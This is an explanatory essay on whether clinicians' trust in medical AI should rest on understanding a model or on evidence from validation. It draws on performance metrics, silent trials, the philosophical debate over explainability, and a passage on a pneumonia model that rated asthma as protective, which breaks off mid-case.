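# Should clinicians trust medical AI because they understand it or because it has been tested?

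## What intrinsic and extrinsic trust mean

Medical AI is software that turns data about a patient into a diagnosis, a risk estimate or a recommendation. Most recent systems are machine-learning models, which developers train on the records of past patients instead of writing the rules by hand. Many are opaque, meaning that even their developers cannot tell from the finished model why a patient got a particular result. Doctors, hospitals and regulators therefore need another way to decide when to rely on them. The literature distinguishes *intrinsic trust*, which rests on understanding how a system reaches its output, from *extrinsic trust*, which rests on evidence of how well it performs.

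A doctor on a hospital ward opens a patient's record and sees a risk score giving a 40% chance of sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) within the next day. She could ask how the program got to 40%, including which measurements pushed the number up and whether she would have weighed them the same way. Or she could ask how often such scores are right, which means finding out how many of the last hundred patients who scored 40% developed sepsis and whether they were like this patient. Answering one question doesn't answer the other. A model that weighs the measurements much as she would can still be wrong a good deal of the time, and nobody may be able to explain why another model is nearly always right.

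### Trust in a contract

Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021) coined the terms "intrinsic trust" and "extrinsic trust" in *Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*. They observed that researchers in explainable AI often gave trust as their purpose but seldom explained what it was. They started from a definition in sociology, in which one person trusts another if she believes the other will act in her interest and makes herself vulnerable to the other's actions. By this definition, trusting a machine also requires taking a risk. A doctor who has already started antibiotics and looks at an AI's score out of curiosity is not trusting it, even if she says on a questionnaire that she does.

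Trusting a model also means trusting it to do something specific, which Jacovi and colleagues call a *contract*. For example, a model may fulfil the contract "predicts sepsis well" but not the contract "predicts sepsis equally well in men and women." The contract also includes the setting, because a model can do well on patients who resemble its training data and badly on patients with features that were rare there. A model is *trustworthy* to a contract if it can fulfil that contract. A person trusts the model to a contract if she perceives it as trustworthy to that contract and accepts being vulnerable to what it does.

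Trustworthiness is a property of the model and trust is an attitude of the user, and either can exist without the other. Jacovi and colleagues call trust *warranted* when the model's trustworthiness causes it. They define causation by intervention, so trust is warranted if changing the model's ability to keep the contract would change the user's trust. Suppose the ward doctor trusts the sepsis score because the screen looks well made. Good screens and good models do tend to go together, since both cost money, but she would trust the score just as much if the model behind the same screen were replaced with one that guesses. Her trust is therefore unwarranted, even if the original model is excellent.

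Researchers can test this definition by experiment. They measure how much people trust the model, secretly make the model worse or better, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust shows how much of it was warranted. Jacovi and colleagues found little work of this kind when they wrote.

*Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence*, an ethics article that adapts the framework to medicine, explains why trusting a good model for a bad reason is a problem. A patient who follows a sound system merely because it is convenient comes to no harm this time, but the same habit will lead him to follow an unsound one. The article also describes the reverse case, in which a user sees one recommendation that agrees with the treatment guidelines and concludes that the whole system is safe. That agreement gives him a good reason to accept the one recommendation, but hardly any reason to accept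 the next.

The same article reports that some ethicists reject the word "trust" for machines as a category mistake, and a convenient one for companies that want to look ethical. Jacovi and colleagues reply that people do attribute intentions to AI systems and feel betrayed by them in a way they don't by a stool that breaks. They would use the word "reliance" where nobody attributes intentions. The choice of word seems to matter little for a hospital, since reliance on a sepsis score can be as well or badly founded as trust in it.

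### Intrinsic trust, strict and loose

Jacovi and colleagues set two conditions for intrinsic trust. The user must understand the model's true reasoning process, and that process must match her prior view of good reasoning on the task. They compare this to a doctor who cites respectable studies for her recommendation. The patient needs to know that the studies are respectable and support the recommendation, even if he can't follow them. Understanding can therefore be fairly coarse, as long as it bears on the contract.

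Simplicity alone does not satisfy both conditions. Anyone can follow a small decision tree, which is a chain of yes-or-no questions ending in an answer. But a layperson who reads a decision tree for choosing chemotherapy gains no intrinsic trust in it, because he doesn't know what a good one would look like.

A weakness of the second condition is that users judge the model against their own expectations, which may be wrong. A doctor with outdated beliefs about sepsis would find nothing wrong with a model whose reasoning matched them, and rereading the model would not show her the mistake.

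Kelly (2026), in *Extrinsic Trust as a Contractual Framework for Accountable AI in Health Care*, uses the same terms more loosely. Kelly defines intrinsic trust as "the sense that clinicians gain" when outputs are interpretable and in line with clinical reasoning. This sense first gets clinicians to engage with a system. The hospital then decides whether to deploy it based on evidence of performance, which Kelly proposes to specify in a contract. Kelly's account of extrinsic trust is similar to Jacovi's, but the two mean different things by intrinsic trust. For Jacovi, a user has it only if she has understood the model correctly, while Kelly's is a sense that clinicians can have even when they are mistaken about the model.

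The gap matters because a doctor can feel that she understands a model when neither of Jacovi's conditions holds. The sepsis score might come with the text "high lactate, low blood pressure", and the doctor might agree with it because she would look for those signs herself. But if a separate program wrote that text, and the score actually rose because someone had ordered a blood test at three in the morning, she has not grasped the true reasoning. Nor would that reasoning have matched her idea of good reasoning if she had seen it. Yet she has the sense that Kelly describes, and she would still have it if the hospital swapped in a worse model with the same text.

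Expertise does not reliably prevent unwarranted trust. Jacovi and colleagues cite an experiment by Kaur and colleagues in which even data scientists, who understood some of the mathematics, were prone to trust models without warrant. They also cite a case in which an interface raised doctors' confidence in a tool without significantly raising their accuracy. A survey that finds clinicians trust a system more after seeing explanations has measured their sense of understanding, and whether the added trust is warranted depends on the model.

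### Interpretable models and post-hoc explanations

Much of the confusion arises because people call two different things explanations. One is an *interpretable model*, which is simple enough for a doctor to read the model itself and see how each input affects the output. Examples include a points score, a regression with a few terms and a small decision tree. A model can be too large to read this way, because nobody can take in a tree with thousands of branches, even if each branch is simple.

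A *post-hoc explanation* is an account of an opaque model's output that a separate method produces after training. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support Using Meta-Predicates and Domain-Specific Languages* (2026) names two well-known methods, LIME and SHAP, both of which assign each input a share of the credit for a result. The *faithfulness* of an explanation is the degree to which it reports what actually drove the output. Faithfulness is hardly in question with an interpretable model, but with a post-hoc explanation it determines whether Jacovi's first condition holds, since an unfaithful explanation doesn't show the user how the model reached its output.

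Writers on medical AI do not always distinguish between ex-ante and ex-post explanations. *Trust in Medical Artificial Intelligence* counts a model as internally trustworthy when its reasoning is explainable "ex-ante or ex-post", and sets no further requirement for ex-post explanations. But it warns that developers can use explainability as a cover for poorly trained models. *Scientific Explanations in Health Sciences* (2026) is stricter. It holds that neither interpretability nor high accuracy is enough for a clinician, who needs explanations that are faithful and fit the clinical context.

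"Validation" can mean two things. The validation that supports extrinsic trust measures a system's results. *Trustworthy Clinical Decision Support* uses the word for an automated check that a decision procedure conforms to agreed standards, such as those a compliance officer would apply. The paper contrasts a path from formal rules through validation to trust with a path from explanation through understanding to trust. Checking conformity is useful, but a procedure can meet every standard and still produce wrong decisions about patients.

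### Extrinsic trust depends on the test

Extrinsic trust also has two conditions. The model must be trustworthy, and so must the evaluation. The comparable doctor has a long record of correct diagnoses, or a degree from a school known for hard examinations. Her patients know nothing about how she thinks and rely on her record or on the examiners.

Jacovi and colleagues consider an evaluation trustworthy if a model can pass it only by being able to keep the contract. This requires accurate and representative data, conditions that have not changed much since the data were collected, and a measure that reflects the contract. Each can fail without the others. For example, the records may label the wrong patients as septic, or the laboratory may have changed its equipment last month. High overall accuracy is also no evidence that a model keeps a contract to serve men and women equally.

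Jacovi and colleagues describe three ways a user can come to extrinsic trust. In one, called *expert proxy*, a competent person examines the model and others rely on her verdict. A ward doctor who takes an engineer's word for it has extrinsic trust even if the engineer examined the model's internal reasoning. But the engineer does not bear the doctor's risk, and to decide whether to believe her, the doctor has to judge the engineer rather than the model.

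*Post-deployment data*, the record of what the model did with patients in actual use, give the most realistic picture. But nobody chooses which patients arrive, so a rare group may hardly appear, and sometimes there is only weak evidence of whether the model was right. *Test sets* are collections of cases with known answers. They resemble real use less closely, but their makers control what goes into them and can design them to test one contract, for instance by assembling large, comparable groups of men and women.

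### Reading a test result

The same model can look good on one performance measure and poor on another. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) applies 32 measures to a single model, ADNEX, which is used before surgery to estimate the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. The test data cover 894 women, and a probability of 10% or more counts as high risk.

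| | Malignant tumour | Benign tumour | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| High risk | 414 | 164 | 578 |
| Low risk | 20 | 296 | 316 |
| Total | 434 | 460 | 894 |

*Sensitivity* is the share of patients with the condition whom the model flags, here 414 of 434, or 95%. *Specificity* is the share of patients without the condition whom it does not flag, here 296 of 460, or 64%. *Positive predictive value* is the share of flagged patients who have the condition, here 414 of 578, or 72%. *AUC*, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with the condition scores higher than a randomly chosen patient without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. ADNEX reached 0.91.

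A doctor looking at a flag wants to know the positive predictive value, the share of flags that are correct, but this changes with how common cancer is in the group tested. Nearly half of these women had cancer. If only 50 in 1,000 had it, the same sensitivity and specificity would mean flags for about 48 of the 50 and about 339 of the other 950, so about one flag in eight would be correct.

AUC has a different limitation, since it depends only on the order of the scores. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing every ADNEX probability by 100 would leave the AUC unchanged, although even a woman at extreme risk would then appear safe. AUC therefore doesn't measure *calibration*, the agreement between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. ADNEX did less well on calibration, as the women had 23% more malignant tumours than its probabilities implied.

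A small invented example shows how to put a number on this. A model gives 60 patients a 10% risk, and 9 of them have the event, which is 15%. It gives another 40 patients a 70% risk, and 20 of them have it, which is 50%. The gaps are 5 and 20 percentage points. Weighting each gap by its share of the patients gives the *expected calibration error*:

0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 20 = 11 percentage points

The single figure doesn't show the direction of the errors. This model underestimates risk in the low group and overestimates it in the high one, and a doctor would want to know both. The figure also depends on how patients are grouped, as Van Calster and colleagues warn. If all 100 patients are put into one group, the average prediction is 34% and the observed rate is 29%, so the error falls to 5 points even though the model hasn't changed. A model that gave every patient a risk of 29% would have an error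 of zero but would be useless for telling patients apart. Kelly lists expected calibration error and a diagram of predicted against observed risk among the evidence that hospitals should demand. Van Calster and colleagues treat the diagram as the main tool, which seems right given how much the number leaves out.

None of these measures shows whether using the model would lead to better decisions. Van Calster and colleagues recommend assessing that with *net benefit*, which weighs the two kinds of error by their harm. A 10% ADNEX threshold means accepting up to nine unnecessary extensive operations for each necessary one, so a false positive subtracts a ninth of what a true positive adds. Net benefit is then (414 − 164/9) / 894, or 0.44. A surgeon who treated every tumour as malignant would get (434 − 460/9) / 894, or 0.43. At this threshold, and in a group with so much cancer, a model with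 an AUC of 0.91 improves only slightly on that.

### From held-out data to monitoring

Functional validation, the testing of a system by its results, usually goes through stages that bring it closer to actual care. Developers first test the model on *held-out data*, which comes from patients in their own dataset whom they kept out of training, to guard against a model that has only memorised its examples. *External validation* uses patients from other places or periods. In a *silent trial*, the model runs on live patients but clinicians cannot see its output, so it cannot affect care. A *randomised trial* assigns patients or clinicians at random to groups with or without the system and compares the results. *Monitoring* continues after deployment. *Artificial Intelligence for Precision Antiarrhythmic Drug Therapy in Atrial Fibrillation*, a review of AI for choosing heart-rhythm drugs, sets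 out much the same sequence, but adds a study of how clinicians use the tool between the silent trial and the randomised one.

A later stage of testing can reveal serious problems that an earlier one missed. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) describes a model at the Hospital for Sick Children in Toronto that used ultrasound images of infants with swollen kidneys to predict who would need surgery. On held-out data it had an AUC of 0.90. In a silent trial on 523 kidneys in late 2020, its AUC was 0.50, with a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of 0%. It had flagged every kidney, so it would have looked perfect to anyone who checked only its sensitivity.

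The team looked for differences between the earlier patients and the new ones. The new patients were younger, and the affected side differed, but giving the model age and side as extra inputs raised the AUC only to 0.51. Then they found that the training images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNGs. After they saved the new images as JPEGs, the AUC on the same patients rose to about 0.85. They retrained the model on both sets of patients and ran a second silent trial, where it reached 0.91. The held-out test could not have exposed the fault, because its images came from the same store as the training images. The model also produced heat maps marking the regions of each image that mattered most, but Kwong and colleagues describe a search through ages, sides and file formats. Heat maps of regions are poorly suited to finding a fault that affects the whole file.

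Few silent trials seem to be this thorough. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* found 75 that met its criteria among 891 articles from 2015 to 2025. Nearly all reported AUC or similar metrics, but far fewer checked the outputs against what clinicians on site had established to be true.

An accurate model can still do harm when doctors use it, which is the argument for randomised trials. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) analyse harmful self-fulfilling prophecies. Suppose a model predicts that a certain kind of patient will do badly even with treatment, so doctors withhold the treatment and the patients do badly. The model's discrimination and calibration look excellent, even though some of those patients might have recovered with treatment. Only a comparison with patients treated without the model would reveal this. Han, Acosta and colleagues,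 in *Randomised controlled trials evaluating artificial intelligence in clinical practice*, counted 86 randomised trials of AI, of which 70 reported positive primary results. That proportion is encouraging, but trials that fail are less likely to be published.

Evidence is thinnest for the last stage. In *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues (2026) searched four databases up to February 2026 for studies of what happens to clinical AI after development. They included 18 studies, only some of which followed systems in live use. Most of the evidence from live use came from radiology and rich countries. They found that monitoring was more useful where the hospital had tied it to a way of correcting the model. Detecting a fall in AUC helps patients only if someone is responsible for recalibrating the system or switching it off.

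## Does a validated model also need to be understood?

Suppose the ward doctor's sepsis model has passed every stage of testing, including a randomised trial, and the hospital monitors it. Philosophers disagree about whether she also needs to know how the model produces a score before she acts on it. Much of their dispute is about a comparison with medicines. Doctors have long prescribed drugs because experience or trials showed that they worked, sometimes decades before anyone knew how. If that is acceptable, using a tested model without understanding it may be acceptable too.

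### The argument from medicines

The philosopher Alex John London made this comparison in 2019. *On the practical, ethical, and legal necessity of clinical Artificial Intelligence explainability* (Blackman and Veerapen, 2025) reviewed 34 publications on the question and found that London had become the figurehead of those who do not require explanations. His counterpart was Luciano Floridi, who wanted to add explicability to the four traditional principles of medical ethics (autonomy, non-maleficence, beneficence and justice). Opinion did not shift towards either side over the six years the publications covered.

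London starts with why people expect experts to explain themselves. A structural engineer can say why a bridge will stand because engineers know nearly all the causes that matter, such as the loads, the materials and the site. Her explanation lets other people check her choices and object to them. An opaque model looks unacceptable by this standard.

But London argues that medicine is not like structural engineering, because much of the causal knowledge is missing. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century before they understood its mechanism. They have prescribed lithium to stabilise mood for half a century and are still uncertain why it works. Few people would conclude that doctors should stop prescribing lithium because they cannot meet the engineer's standard.

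Medical explanations have also often been wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to smaller operations because they believed removing more tissue would make breast cancer less likely to return, until trials showed this was false. In another trial, researchers gave high doses of beta-carotene and a form of vitamin A to people at high risk of lung cancer. They stopped the trial early because those taking the supplements had more lung cancer and more deaths than the comparison group. About nine in ten drugs that enter development never win approval. London infers that a plausible mechanism is weaker evidence for a treatment than a careful test of its results.

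He adds that doctors' own judgement is opaque. A doctor who gives a frail 85-year-old less than the usual dose draws on associations from experience that she can't fully describe, and an equally qualified colleague might decide differently. Researchers can at least measure a model's accuracy on thousands of cases and improve it.

Accuracy then matters most. A less accurate model misses more disease and sends more healthy people for tests, so anyone who prefers it for its simplicity has to show a benefit that makes up for the harm. London doubts that such a benefit exists, because these models learn associations, not causes. For instance, a model may have learned that patients with a negative cocaine test on file are more likely to return to hospital. A doctor who sees this association doesn't learn how to prevent their readmission, but may be tempted to act on it anyway.

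London concludes that regulators should restrict each medical model to tasks on which it has proved accurate, much as they approve drugs for specific uses, rather than require every model to be explainable. London also wants them to ask for prospective trials comparing the model with existing care, followed by audits. A high AUC on held-out data would fall far short of this standard.

Blackman and Veerapen support the premise about accuracy with a piece of mathematics. The explainable models for a task are a subset of all possible models for it, so

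best performance among explainable models ≤ best performance among all models

A rule that allows only explainable models therefore cannot raise the best achievable performance, and may lower it. This is true of the best models that could exist, but a hospital chooses among the few that do exist, and an explainable model may be the best of those. Even among all possible models, the best explainable one may perform as well as any other, and the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin denies that opaque models necessarily perform better.

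### How far a model resembles a drug

Aspirin works the same way from year to year, but *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms* (Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues, 2021) points out that many algorithms change as they take in new data, and how they work depends on the people who build them. A trial of last year's version is therefore only indirect evidence about this year's. Developers can deal with this by freezing the model or retesting it after each update, but a doctor's trust then has to be in a particular version.

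Even a frozen model can become less accurate when the world changes. Véliz and colleagues imagine a model that grades the severity of cancer and has learned to associate a certain postcode, where a factory emits toxins, with worse disease. When a scan from a patient who lives there is ambiguous, the model rightly favours a serious grade. If the factory closes five years later and the extra risk disappears, the model may still favour serious grades for these patients, and some will have surgery for tumours that would never have harmed them. Their doctors are unlikely to notice, because a patient who recovers from unnecessary surgery looks like a success.

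Moving a model between hospitals carries a similar risk. Blackman and Veerapen quote the objection that doctors generally expect a drug's effect in a trial to carry over to ordinary care, while a model may fail at another hospital in the same city. The example given is a model that detected diabetic eye disease better than expert ophthalmologists during development, but could not grade many images at a hospital in Thailand because of poor lighting. The Toronto kidney model failed because of a change in file format, which would not affect a drug.

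Blackman and Veerapen answer that such failures come from the data and the testing, and that explaining each output would not have prevented them. That seems right about dim lighting, a problem that becomes obvious as soon as anyone tries the model on site. But their answer also implies that models differ from drugs, because a hospital can usually rely on a drug trial done elsewhere but needs to test a model again on its own patients and equipment.

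Many models also lack the trial that the comparison with lithium assumes. *Beware Explanations from AI in Health Care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) argues that the effectiveness of a medical AI device depends largely on how its users behave, so a proper trial would have to test the device with its users. Yet the paper also reports that the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had by then cleared most such devices by a route that usually requires no clinical trial. The manufacturer only has to show that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. This is consistent with London's argument, since he asks for trials, but a developer without one cannot justify its model by comparing it to lithium.

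Another critic whom Blackman and Veerapen quote objects to the comparison with lithium for a different reason. A doctor may not know why lithium works, but she knows why she is prescribing it, and she would hold back if people of her patient's age or ethnicity were barely represented in the trials. With an opaque recommendation, she doesn't know which factors counted. Blackman and Veerapen reply that she can compare her patient with the people in the training data. She can do this if the developer has published who they were, but only for differences that were recorded, which would include the patients' ages but probably not the lighting in the room.

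### The Validation View and the Explanation View

The philosopher Sune Holm (2023) defines two views of when a clinician is justified in using an opaque device's output in *On the Justified Use of AI Decision Support in Evidence-Based Medicine*. On the *Validation View*, she is justified if the device has passed validation by the standards for drugs and medical devices. On the *Explanation View*, she is justified only if she also has a post-hoc explanation that enables her to understand why the model produced that output. The two views therefore conflict only over models that have passed validation but come without such an explanation.

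Holm defends the Explanation View by appealing to the principles of evidence-based medicine, the practice of basing care on the best available research. He points out that this practice also requires clinical expertise in applying the research and attention to what the patient values. Many of its advocates endorse the ideal of *shared decision-making*, in which doctor and patient weigh the options together.

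In an example Holm takes from Bjerring and Busch, an opaque system ranks the treatments for a woman with breast cancer, puts removal of both breasts first and lists the side effects. She will want to know why the system predicts a better outcome from this than from the alternatives, and her doctor can tell her only that it is usually right. Holm thinks that answer is not enough to justify deferring to the system, however thoroughly it has been validated. He limits the claim to decisions that patient and doctor ought to share, and accepts that validated accuracy may sometimes be enough for other decisions.

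The example is convincing about what the patient is owed, but less convincing that a post-hoc explanation would provide it. Such an explanation might show that tumour size and a gene variant moved the operation up the list. The patient was asking why losing both breasts would be better for her, and the evidence on that comes from studies comparing operations. Still, a doctor who knew that the gene variant had mattered would know which studies to look up, which would improve the conversation.

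### Computational reliabilism

Reliabilism is the theory that a belief is justified if a reliable process produced it. For example, people are justified in believing what they see even if they know nothing about how eyes work. In *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, Durán and Jongsma (2021) apply this idea to medical AI and call it *computational reliabilism*. In their example, an opaque system calculates chemotherapy doses. Staff are justified in believing that a dose is right because the system is reliable, even if they can't trace the calculation.

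The formal version compares a reliable system with an unreliable one that has been right so far by luck:

P(next results trustworthy | reliable system) > P(next results trustworthy | lucky system)

This alone sets a low bar. If the lucky system has a 50% chance of getting the next doses right, a system with a 60% chance satisfies the inequality, and no oncologist would accept it. The theory therefore depends on its *reliability indicators*, the kinds of evidence that entitle people to call a system reliable. Durán and Jongsma take four of them from earlier work on computer simulations:

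- *Verification and validation*: checking the system's answers against known solutions and against experimental data.
- *Robustness analysis*: finding out whether a result reflects the core of the model or is an artefact, for instance of a poor simplification.
- *A history of implementations*, including the unsuccessful ones.
- *Expert knowledge*: the judgement of specialists who evaluate and approve the system.

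They are most interested in expert knowledge, partly because a system's reliability varies between institutions. Their example is IBM's Watson for Oncology, which was not equally reliable in New York and in Copenhagen.

Durán and Jongsma also argue that transparency cannot justify trust in a model. If a second program explains an opaque model, its user needs a reason to believe the explanation is correct. She has only an appealing picture, such as a heat map, from a program that may be just as opaque. A third program that explained the second would need the same justification. This is a strong objection to post-hoc explanations, but it does not apply to interpretable models, because a doctor can read a points score without a second program.

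Véliz and colleagues observe that the paper presents computational reliabilism as doing without transparency, yet elsewhere calls transparency "necessary, although not sufficient" for reliability. In *Response to our reviewers* (2021), Durán and Jongsma describe their theory as an alternative to transparency and stress that the list of indicators is open and has no fixed ranking. They are willing to add a measure of the system's uncertainty, as a reviewer suggested. An open list is easy to defend against the charge that something is missing, but a hospital can't use it to decide how much evidence is enough.

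Véliz and colleagues also doubt that the four indicators would expose a model like the one in the factory example. They argue that only a randomised trial can reveal that a model is causing overtreatment. Durán (2025) has since restated the theory for machine learning, and now counts an algorithm as reliable if people specified, coded, used and maintained it with the help of such indicators. Because it includes maintenance, the restated theory at least covers the ageing of a model.

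The philosopher Paul Humphreys raises a newer objection to reliabilism, arguing that reliability depends on how bad the errors are as well as how often they occur. Two dosing systems might each be wrong once in a thousand patients, but if one is out by 5% and the other gives ten times the right dose, an oncologist would use only the first. *In defense of reliabilist epistemology of algorithms* (Durán, 2025) defends reliabilism against this objection. A hospital can address the problem in practice by recording the size of errors as well as their number, which doesn't require examining how the model works. However, rare errors take a great many cases to find, so a dangerous one may not have happened yet.

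Durán and Jongsma argue that a justified belief is not enough to justify an act. Their example is an algorithm that detects a raised risk of sepsis in a premature baby. Some doctors would give antibiotics at once, while others would wait for symptoms because the drugs have side effects and the baby may never fall ill. Both groups believe the algorithm and put safety first, but they disagree about what to do.

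### What present explanations can justify

Holm reports a criticism of explanations by three researchers in the field, Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam (2021), who start from an *interpretability gap*. A heat map of a lung image shows which area mattered to the model but not what it was about that area that mattered. The doctor has to fill this gap herself, and she will probably assume that the model responded to what she would have noticed, so her agreement with it rests partly on her own assumption. Ghassemi and her co-authors think explanations are useful for developing models, but they caution against using them to justify a single output. They would rely on rigorous validation in many different populations, with evidence that patients' outcomes improve and that marginalised groups are not harmed.

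In a talk covered by the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi recommended using explanations to audit models for flaws and biases, and warned that advice that seems transparent can make people overconfident. An explanation can be good enough for an auditor but not for a doctor, because an auditor can look at thousands of explanations, notice that something irrelevant keeps appearing and test whether it matters, while a doctor with a patient waiting has only one explanation and little time to check it.

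Babic and colleagues explain why post-hoc explanations often fall short. The explaining program is usually trained to imitate the opaque model's predictions, not to predict patients' actual outcomes. Often it imitates the model only for cases close to the one in question. The imitation can't be perfect, since a perfect one could replace the original. The doctor therefore reads a rationale that may not be the real reason for the prediction. They call the result "ersatz understanding". They add that changing a few pixels in an image can produce a very different explanation, and that even experts may be unable to say why.

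Even an accurate explanation can mislead. *In humble defence of unexplainable black box prediction models in healthcare* (2025) warns that users find it hard not to read explanations as statements about causes. For example, a model might give a higher risk of death to patients whom a chaplain has visited, because the visits are a good sign of how ill patients are. A doctor who thinks the model is treating the visits as a cause of death may dismiss a sound model as absurd. When an explanation fits what she already believes, reading it causally strengthens that belief. The paper argues that trust should rest on validation and on studies of whether a model improves the decisions that doctors and patients make together.

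Holm replies that a simplified explanation can still be a real one. The ideal gas law leaves out many details of actual gases, yet it helps people understand how they behave. This is a fair answer to the claim that an explanation is worthless unless it is completely faithful. But physicists know when the gas law is inaccurate, whereas a doctor doesn't know when a heat map is. Holm accepts that explanation methods still have to meet the standard of validated scientific models, and thinks it premature to assume that they never will. Meeting that standard would require testing them. A doctor who understands a model through a post-hoc explanation is therefore relying on extrinsic trust in the program that produced the explanation.

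### Spotting an error in one patient

Validation measures how often a model is wrong, but it doesn't identify which predictions are wrong. Of the 578 women whom ADNEX classified as high risk, 164 had benign tumours, and a surgeon could not have identified them from any performance figure. Supporters of explanations say that a doctor who could see the model's reasons might recognise its mistakes and overrule it. They also worry that when an opaque model contradicts a doctor's own diagnosis, she has only the model's record to weigh against her reasons.

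Doctors may be poor at catching a model's mistakes even with explanations. Blackman and Veerapen cite findings that clinicians struggle to tell accurate AI predictions from inaccurate ones, and experiments have tested whether explanations help. Doctors can also catch mistakes in other ways. In their response to reviewers, Durán and Jongsma say that physicians should at least be able to judge whether an output is reasonable and to understand the input data and its quality. A doctor who sees a potassium level entered as 40 instead of 4.0 can discard the score without knowing anything about the model. A measure of uncertainty would flag some other doubtful cases.

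That leaves the patients whose data are correct but for whom the model gives a confident, plausible and wrong answer. A faithful account of the model's reasoning might expose some of these errors, which no validation study will do. The argument therefore supports interpretable models more than post-hoc explanations, which may not reflect the model's actual reasoning in these cases.

### Adding what the model does not know

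A doctor nearly always knows something that isn't in the data. Holm describes the doctor's task as fitting the model's output into a fuller picture of the patient, and a small calculation shows why opacity makes this harder. Suppose the sepsis score is 40%, the patient's daughter says he has been confused since the morning, and, among patients with otherwise identical inputs to the model, such confusion is three times as common in those with sepsis as in those without. Multiplying the original odds of 40 to 60 by three gives 120 to 60, or a 67% probability of sepsis.

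But if a nurse had typed the daughter's remark into the record, and the model uses nursing notes, the 40% already reflects it. The right figure is still 40%, and the doctor who raises it to 67% has counted the remark twice.

Blackman and Veerapen accept that an explanation might help a doctor to incorporate an output, but deny that she needs one. Often a list of the inputs would be enough. If the score uses only eight laboratory values, she knows that it doesn't take into account anything the daughter said. The list is less helpful when the input is the whole record or an image. For such cases, Babic and colleagues usefully suggest letting users rerun the model with different inputs. The doctor could delete the nurse's note and see whether the score falls. She would learn what she needs without an explanation of the model's internals, although the score might also reflect the confusion indirectly,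 for instance through an order for a brain scan.

### Responsibility for the decision

Doctors are responsible for their decisions. Holm argues that anyone with this responsibility must be able to justify their reasoning, and can hardly do so if part of it is inaccessible to them. Blackman and Veerapen quote authors who fear that doctors will protect themselves by always following the model. Others imagine a doctor in court who says that the model's advice seemed reasonable. The patient's lawyer would cite the injury as proof that it wasn't, and the doctor would have no reasons to offer in reply.

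Durán and Jongsma answer that doctors already take responsibility for machines, such as MRI scanners, whose workings they can't fully explain. Blackman and Veerapen agree with the conclusion but reject the example, because the radiologists who interpret the scans do understand the physics. They prefer to compare medical AI with clinical guidelines, since about half of guideline recommendations rest on expert opinion alone and doctors use them without being bound by them. This comparison is also inexact, because the people who write a guideline can explain their reasons, and a doctor who disagrees with it can find out what she is disagreeing with.

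Their better point is that a doctor should be judged after an injury on whether she decided reasonably with the information she had, since a good decision can turn out badly. If she consulted a well-tested model, examined the patient and considered the alternatives, she can cite this in her defence. Babic and colleagues add that a post-hoc explanation may hinder an inquiry, because it only approximates the function that produced the output. One author in the review suggests that a court would learn more from experts with access to the model's parameters, training data and test results.

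A thought experiment in the review supports the other side. Two patients suffer the same harm from the same sort of faulty output. The two models were equally well validated, but only one was interpretable. If the doctor who used the interpretable model is more to blame, then interpretability matters to accountability. She plausibly is, since she could have seen the fault. However, this shows that an interpretable model places more of the responsibility on the doctor. It makes patients safer only if doctors in her position look for such faults and notice them.

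Durán and Jongsma think responsibility should include preventing harm as well as answering for it. They expect doctors to know a system's limits and to watch for decline in their own skills, but they agree with a reviewer that expecting doctors to be programmers as well would be too much.

### Informed consent

Some authors argue that because patients have a right to decide about their own treatment, they must be able to learn why a model recommended it. Blackman and Veerapen quote one who argues that an explanation gives a patient with bad news some dignity, because she at least understands how her doctors reached their conclusion.

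Opponents reply that patients have never needed to know how a treatment works to consent to it. A patient who agrees to take lithium needs to know its possible benefits and harms. Blackman and Veerapen add that doctors often make diagnoses without being able to explain the condition. By one estimate, up to two-thirds of patients get no biomedical explanation for at least one of their symptoms, and doctors reach some diagnoses only by ruling out everything else. They observe that nobody has argued that such patients can't consent to treatment.

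Véliz and colleagues raise the harder problem that a recommendation can contain a value judgement. If a model recommends chemotherapy, the recommendation may put a longer life ahead of a more comfortable one, and neither doctor nor patient can tell whether it does. Durán and Jongsma had argued that offering only one option threatens autonomy, and that the model should instead show several, with their risks, for doctor and patient to discuss. That helps, but the order in which the options are listed still reflects a preference.

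Disclosure seems to be much of the remedy. The developers chose what the model should predict or maximise, such as survival at five years, and they can disclose that choice without explaining how the model works. A doctor can then tell her patient that the system ranks treatments by length of life and does not account for pain. Disclosure works less well for a model trained on past doctors' choices, because its rankings may reflect preferences that nobody wrote down.

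### Fair allocation

Blackman and Veerapen's review also includes an argument from justice, that when a decision distributes something scarce, the people who lose out are entitled to object. Babic and colleagues generally oppose requiring explanations, but they make an exception for such decisions. Their example is a system that uses predictions of kidney damage to allocate a limited number of dialysis machines. They would use an interpretable model, with rules and reasons fixed in advance, even if it were somewhat less accurate. A post-hoc explanation would not be enough, because a refused patient needs to dispute the actual rule.

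Blackman and Veerapen agree that an opaque system should not make such decisions alone. They would allow it to advise a person who makes the decision and can give reasons for it, since the patient could then appeal against those reasons. How much this protects the patient depends on how often that person departs from the advice. Someone who follows the score every time is in effect leaving the decision to the model, without knowing how it produced the score.

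## The pneumonia model that rated asthma as protective

In the mid-1990s, researchers in Pittsburgh built models to predict which patients with pneumonia would die. Doctors wanted to admit high-risk patients and treat the rest at home with antibiotics, because home treatment costs far less and avoids the dangers of a hospital stay. One of the models learned that patients with a history of asthma were less likely to die than other patients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes the case.

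*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) describes the main dataset, which covers 14,199 adults admitted with pneumonia to 78 American hospitals. About 11% of them died. Patients with asthma really did die less often than average. Doctors knew that pneumonia is dangerous for people with asthma and usually sent them straight to intensive care, which was effective enough to bring their death rate below the average.

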